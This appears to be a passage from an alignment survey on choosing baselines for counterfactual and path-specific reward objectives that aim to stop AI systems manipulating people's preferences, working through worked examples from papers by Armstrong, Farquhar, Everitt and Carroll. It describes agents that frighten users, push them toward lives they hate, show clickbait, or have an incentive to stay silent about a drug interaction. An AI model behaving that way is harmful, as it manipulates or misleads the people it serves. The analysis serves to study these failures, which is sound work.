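When the delicate state is a reward function, changing the baseline can reverse which behaviour counts as correct. In the banker-or-doctor grid of Armstrong and colleagues, the counterfactual agent is rewarded according to the career the mother would have named. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent earns 0.9 for fetching the stethoscope and −0.1 for taking the money.

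Armstrong and colleagues ran only this baseline, but their formula also gives scores for other baselines. Each table cell shows the score for going straight to the money, then the score for going straight to the stethoscope.

| Baseline | Both parents say "doctor" | Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | −0.1 / 0.9 | 9.9 / −0.1 |
| Ask the father | −0.1 / 0.9 | −0.1 / 0.9 |
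| Ask either parent at random | −0.1 / 0.9 | 4.9 / 0.4 |
| Ask nobody | 4.9 / 0.4 | 4.9 / 0.4 |

Which parent the baseline consults matters only if the parents disagree, in which case changing from the mother to the father turns the best action into the worst. Both versions are uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, and neither involves forecast error, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one. Choosing a parent at random averages the two answers, which favours the money because its reward is larger.

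The two standards also conflict in the version where the parents answer independently. The agent that asks the mother earns 5.0 by her standard but 2.25 by the father's.

In the last row, the robot takes the money even when both parents would have said "doctor". A robot that asks nobody receives no answer, so the learning process splits its belief evenly between the two careers. A null baseline can cause the same problem for a recommender that learns from ratings, because a person who never joined the service never rated a post. The operator would have to imagine asking this person for ratings, so the baseline would include a survey as well as the absence of the service.

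### Three baselines in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues compared three baselines in Krueger and colleagues' recommender simulation, using 100 runs. The simulation has ten user types and ten article types. Recommenders learn from clicks for 2,000 steps, and every ten steps copies of the best-scoring ones replace the worst. Without correction, this selection favors recommenders that have made their users more predictable.

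The correction changed only the score used for selection. One version calculated it with users' initial preferences. Another used the preferences they would have had if a random policy had picked their articles. The third used a hand-written rule under which each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly at each step. All three reduced preference drift by similar amounts, though the random-policy version reduced it slightly more. None noticeably reduced recommendation accuracy, and each increased training time by less than 15%.

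Some drift remained in every case, and even a completely random recommender caused some. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, which strengthens their interest in those topics whether or not the recommender is rewarded for this.

The similar results are only weak evidence that the choice of baseline is unimportant. In this simulation only articles change preferences, so the initial preferences describe the uninfluenced user exactly, while the random policy describes a user the system has already changed. The random policy still produced slightly less drift, so a smaller baseline gap did not mean less real influence. The programmers could also calculate each baseline from the simulation's rules, which removed the forecasting problem that distinguishes the baselines in practice. They measured how far preferences moved, but the choice of baseline also determines whose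 preferences the recommender serves.

The table below compares the six baselines. Its preference figures come from the drift example, with the rule that moves preferences 2% of the way towards 0.5 and a current policy that shows content at 0.6.

| Baseline | Main assumption | Data needed | Distance from the data | Preference after ten steps (gap) | How the agent could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
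| Null action | "Nothing" has a clear and harmless meaning | People living without the service | Large if almost everyone uses it | 0.30 (0) | Through faulty inference about the user, or through past influence if it restarts |
| Random policy | Random content does little harm | A group that sees only random content | Small with such a group, otherwise large | 0.43 (0.13) | By changing what authors write |
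| Prior policy | The earlier policy was acceptable | Existing logs | Small at first, growing as the logs age | 0.69 (0.39) | By becoming the next prior policy |
| Frozen state | People would otherwise change little | One measurement per user | None at first, growing as the user changes | 0.30 (0) | By influencing the user before the measurement |
| Hand-written rule | The designer knows how people change | None to write the rule, but some to check it | Unknown until somebody checks it | 0.34 (0.04) | Only if the designer refits the rule to influenced users |
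| Current policy, sampled again | An action inflates all approval equally | Feedback on separately drawn actions | None | 0.50 (0.20) | Through the combined effect of all its actions |

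## What an accurate simulation still gets wrong

Even if the user model is perfect and the baseline influences nobody, so that forecast error and baseline gap are both zero, the agent can still treat people badly. This is because it serves users as they would have been under the baseline, and the actual users who live with the results have turned out differently.

### Corrections the baseline person would not have made

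Everitt and colleagues test their designs on a small grid where an agent moves rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. A counterfactual-reward agent behaves well when its safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there, because the user would have corrected the function under that policy.

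If the safe policy were to stand still, the counterfactual user would never have had the chance to correct anything. Even if the agent simulated that user perfectly, the counterfactual reward function would still favour rocks, and the agent would go on collecting them after the real user had corrected it.

The same thing can happen when a person learns something true from the agent. Suppose an assistant orders a shopper's groceries, and its baseline is to order, without comment, whatever the shopper requests. The shopper likes grapefruit juice and has just started a medicine that interacts dangerously with it. The assistant mentions the interaction, and the shopper confirms it with a pharmacist and stops requesting the juice. The shopper's ratings, using invented numbers, are as follows.

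| | Juice in the order | No juice |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper under the baseline | 5 | 0 |
| Shopper after the warning | −20 | 0 |

Under counterfactual reward, the assistant keeps ordering the juice, because the shopper would still want it if nobody had mentioned the interaction. The assistant gains nothing by giving the warning. If the shopper can cancel the juice, the assistant loses 5 points a week by giving it, and so has a reason to keep quiet. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world, which is false when people act on what they learn. A path-specific objective that treats the shopper's belief as delicate would remove the reason to keep quiet. Its simulated shopper keeps the baseline belief and never cancels, so warning and silence score the same, but the agent would still order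 the juice.

These objectives protect people from manipulation in the same way that they ignore a real change of mind. If the assistant had used a false story to scare the shopper off grapefruit and sell a more expensive juice, the designer would want it to gain nothing from the shopper's new preference. The objective compares the shopper with the baseline, and a real change of mind moves the shopper as far from that baseline as a manipulated one does.

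Restarting the baseline from the shopper's present state would stop the assistant from ordering the juice, but it would also make the assistant act on the false story. A baseline that included truthful warnings would handle the medicine correctly if the designer had anticipated that case.

Another possibility is to take the shopper's tastes from the baseline and their beliefs from the facts. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changing reward functions mentions scoring each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. It adds that separating beliefs from preferences is very hard and that the designer still has to make value judgements. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, explains part of the difficulty. Reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else, and the second part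 depends on their beliefs. The shopper might have rated the juice 5 for its flavour or because they believe it is good for the heart, and we can't tell which from the rating alone. Somebody must also decide which beliefs are correct, which is easier for a drug interaction than for a political question.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a way to recover from ignored corrections. An agent that ignores future changes to its learning process has no reason to resist them, so if counterfactual reward causes trouble, the user can switch the agent to the current reward function. The shopper could then stop the juice. However, somebody has to notice the problem, and a person the agent has misled could also make the switch, which would lead the agent to follow their mistaken wishes.

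### Scoring each step by the natural course

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper provides a general model of such cases, which they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. The dynamic version has a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything in the person that affects how they judge the agent's actions. The agent's action can change both the outside world and $\theta$:

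$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Two cognitive states can judge the same step differently, so a designer has to choose whose judgement counts. One of the eight objectives in the paper, "natural shifts", uses the judgement the person would have had at that step if the agent had done nothing:

$$\max_\pi E\Big[\sum_{t} \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\; R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

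Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues list the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues among the proposals that implicitly resemble this one. Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows every reward function and how each action changes the person, so their results do not depend on forecast error. They think this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulties remain even with full knowledge.

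The objective works for Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories until a system shows him some. Diana, another of the paper's characters, is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do now but will be glad she did once she has energy. The rewards at each step are the same in both cases.

| | Bob before influence, or Diana tired | Bob after influence, or Diana energised |
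|---|---|---|
| Agent does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Agent shows a conspiracy theory, or nudges | −100 | 100 |

If the agent does nothing, Bob stays uninfluenced and Diana stays tired. The natural-shifts objective therefore always uses the first column, and the agent leaves both of them alone. That seems right for Bob. For Diana, it may respect her wishes or fail to help her, and Carroll and colleagues are unsure which. Their main point is that the two cases are mathematically identical, so an objective computed only from the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike. A designer who wants the trainer to nudge Diana has to add a judgement about which influence is legitimate.

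### The poet

Doing nothing was at least harmless for Bob. But in an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the same objective pushes a person away from the course his life would otherwise have taken.

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would hate living as one. Under inaction Derek would keep his ambition, so the natural-shifts objective scores every step by the preferences he would have then, which favor the assistant making him a poet. The best policy under this objective is to keep encouraging him indefinitely. Once he is a poet, the real Derek rates each step at −10, so fifty steps add up to −500, but the agent's score does not include these ratings.

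The agent gains nothing from Derek's unhappiness. It changes his mind only because the life his baseline self values most makes him miserable. A better forecast wouldn't help, since the agent already correctly predicts that he would have kept his ambition.

Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as undesirable but say that readers may disagree. They could reasonably do so, because Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, and people often help friends through hard things on those terms. It is harder to defend an assistant that keeps encouraging him for years after he has come to hate the life and wants to stop. It would help to know whether Derek accepts becoming someone who hates poetry, but the model gives him no way to say so. Its reward functions rate the agent's actions and cannot directly rate a change from one reward function to another.

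Whether a path-specific agent would make the same mistake depends on how the encouragement works. If the assistant arranges a writing course and a quiet room, the path-specific score includes the results, valued according to Derek's baseline wishes. If the encouragement changes his motivation, and the designer has declared motivation delicate, the simulated Derek stays unmotivated and the assistant gains nothing.

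In another of the paper's examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two units, which his original self would rate at 0, an improvement on −1. The anxious Charlie rates this at −5. The natural-shifts agent frightens him, because his real anxiety makes him drink more and his baseline self rates the result. A path-specific objective also holds his aim at its baseline value when it predicts his drinking. The simulated Charlie drinks one unit whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to frighten him. Carroll and colleagues call the example somewhat implausible, but it shows that a designer has to use the baseline person both to predict behaviour and to judge the results.

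### The reader who never learns

A perfect forecast can also hide harm that an ordinary objective would detect. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, misleading headlines attract readers at first but leave them disillusioned with the service. The following numbers are invented.

| Clicks per step | Trusting reader | Disillusioned reader |
|---|---|---|
| News | 2 | 1 |
| Clickbait | 3 | 0 |

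Suppose the baseline is to show news, which keeps the reader trusting, and that one step of clickbait disillusions them. Over ten steps, the natural-shifts objective gives clickbait a score of 30 and news 20, because its simulated reader stays trusting. An agent maximising this objective shows clickbait and gets 3 real clicks. An agent maximising real clicks would show news for nine steps and clickbait on the last, for a total of 21. It would avoid most of the harm because disillusioning the reader earlier would lower its score.

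The designer could fix this by declaring the reader's trust robust instead of delicate, so that losing it would affect the score. Farquhar and colleagues similarly treat loyalty to a recommender as robust. They call deciding which states are delicate a complicated ethical decision. That decision also affects what the agent can learn from its mistakes, because harm that reaches the score only through a delicate state doesn't change the score.

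Restarting the forecast at every step can trap people in a different way. Suppose Bob already likes conspiracy theories, but would lose interest after one step without them. The agent plans from the present, so it judges the first step by Bob's current preferences and later steps by the preferences he would have after losing interest. Its best plan is to show one more conspiracy theory and then stop. But showing it keeps Bob interested, so the agent makes the same plan again at the next step and never stops.

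### Forbidding any departure from the natural course

Carroll and colleagues also define a stricter objective. The agent maximises the person's actual reward at each moment, but may only use policies that leave the course of the person's cognitive states as it would have been under inaction:

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

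where $H$ is the number of steps. This rules out making Derek a poet, frightening Charlie and disillusioning the reader.

This condition leaves the agent able to do very little. In all five examples for which the paper lists the best policies, the constrained agent does exactly what the inaction policy would have done. A real recommender would have the same difficulty, because almost any post changes a reader slightly and the condition allows no change. The grocery assistant could not mention the drug interaction. A designer could permit small changes, but would then have to decide how large a change is acceptable and whether the size of a change is a good measure of its harm.

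The constraint also does not detect changes that cancel out across people, because it compares probabilities. In model B of the coin example, a message reverses every user's preference but leaves the overall split even, so an agent that sent it would satisfy the constraint exactly. To exclude such cases, the designer would have to compare each person with their own counterfactual, which experiments cannot generally identify.

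As an alternative that permits some influence, Carroll and colleagues propose a rule called ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy qualifies if every cognitive state the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as inaction:

$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \;\ge\; E_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

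The agent chooses a qualifying policy only if no other qualifying policy is better for some states and worse for none. In the paper's example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all consider staying stuck the worst outcome, so the agent may encourage either career.

The rule gives each possible self a veto. Bob as he was before the influence would veto conspiracy theories, and the tired Diana would veto the nudge. In the grocery example, the uninformed shopper would veto an assistant that gave the warning and stopped ordering juice, because that shopper rates an order with juice at 5 and one without it at 0. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only policy that qualifies, and suggest this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

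*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions the assumption behind all of these objectives that preferences adequately represent human values. If they don't, choosing between Derek's ambitious preferences and his unhappy ones may not settle what the assistant should do.

### Influence without an incentive to influence

Whether Derek's assistant has an incentive to influence him depends on the definition. If the assistant helps only through practical arrangements, Derek's real state of mind does not affect its score, so it has no control incentive in the causal-diagram sense. But it does have an incentive for influence as Carroll and colleagues define it, because every optimal policy makes Derek's cognitive states develop differently than they would under inaction.

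They illustrate the difference with an agent that earns reward only for acting unpredictably. People's opinions don't affect its reward, but if random behaviour changes those opinions, a successfully trained agent will change them. Their definition counts this effect, while the causal-diagram definition treats it as a side effect. The causal-diagram definition is narrower and better for finding out why an agent influences people, while theirs is better for predicting whether it will.

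The difference matters little if side effects are harmless, which is what Farquhar and colleagues' stability condition requires. They explain the condition using the distinction in computing between safety from accidents and security against attackers. Making users type "Delete my_repo" before a program deletes their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. Removing a control incentive is like removing the attacker, so it is enough only where accidents are already unlikely to do damage. They think this could be true of a reward function stored on an isolated computer, and of political beliefs. But anything an agent can manipulate must be unstable under some behaviour, so they treat stability as a matter of degree that has to be assessed empirically.

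They also say it could fail because the content that best suits a user's current worldview may happen to radicalise that user. Suppose the outrage feed in the two-feed example got 45 clicks from readers with broad tastes instead of 30, beating the varied feed's 40. A path-specific agent with a perfect forecast would then choose the outrage feed and narrow those readers' tastes, even though the narrowing added nothing to its score.

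How much removing the incentive helps therefore depends on how closely a feed's immediate appeal correlates with its power to change users' tastes. Suppose a recommender chooses from 100 feeds, with both qualities normally distributed. An ordinary agent gives the two qualities equal weight, because changed tastes bring later clicks. A path-specific agent considers only a feed's appeal to the baseline user. The table shows how many standard deviations above average the chosen feed's power to change tastes is.

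| Correlation between appeal and power to change tastes | Ordinary agent | Path-specific agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

With no correlation, removing the incentive eliminates the excess. At a correlation of 0.4 it removes about half, and at 0.8 only a sixth. A wider search makes the side effect larger because it finds feeds with more extreme appeal. With 10,000 feeds and a correlation of 0.4, the path-specific agent's figure rises from 1.0 to about 1.5. A more capable agent could therefore change people more, even with no incentive to do so.

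The original proposals had a narrower purpose, so these failures don't refute them. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to remove a motive for manipulation in cases where nobody can say which preferences are good, and in their own recommender experiment preferences still drifted after the motive was gone. Everitt and colleagues also state that their methods leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function. Removing the motive is still useful at every correlation in the table. It also stops an agent from searching for new ways to change people, which the table doesn't cover because both agents in it have the same feeds.

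Carroll and colleagues' examples prove that the failures are possible but are too simple to show how often they would occur in real services. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using path-specific agents to study side effects of this kind. An operator could train one agent with the incentive and another without it, assign each to a random group of users, and compare both groups with a third that receives the baseline. Any difference between the group whose agent lacked the incentive and the baseline group would be a side effect, provided training had removed the incentive.
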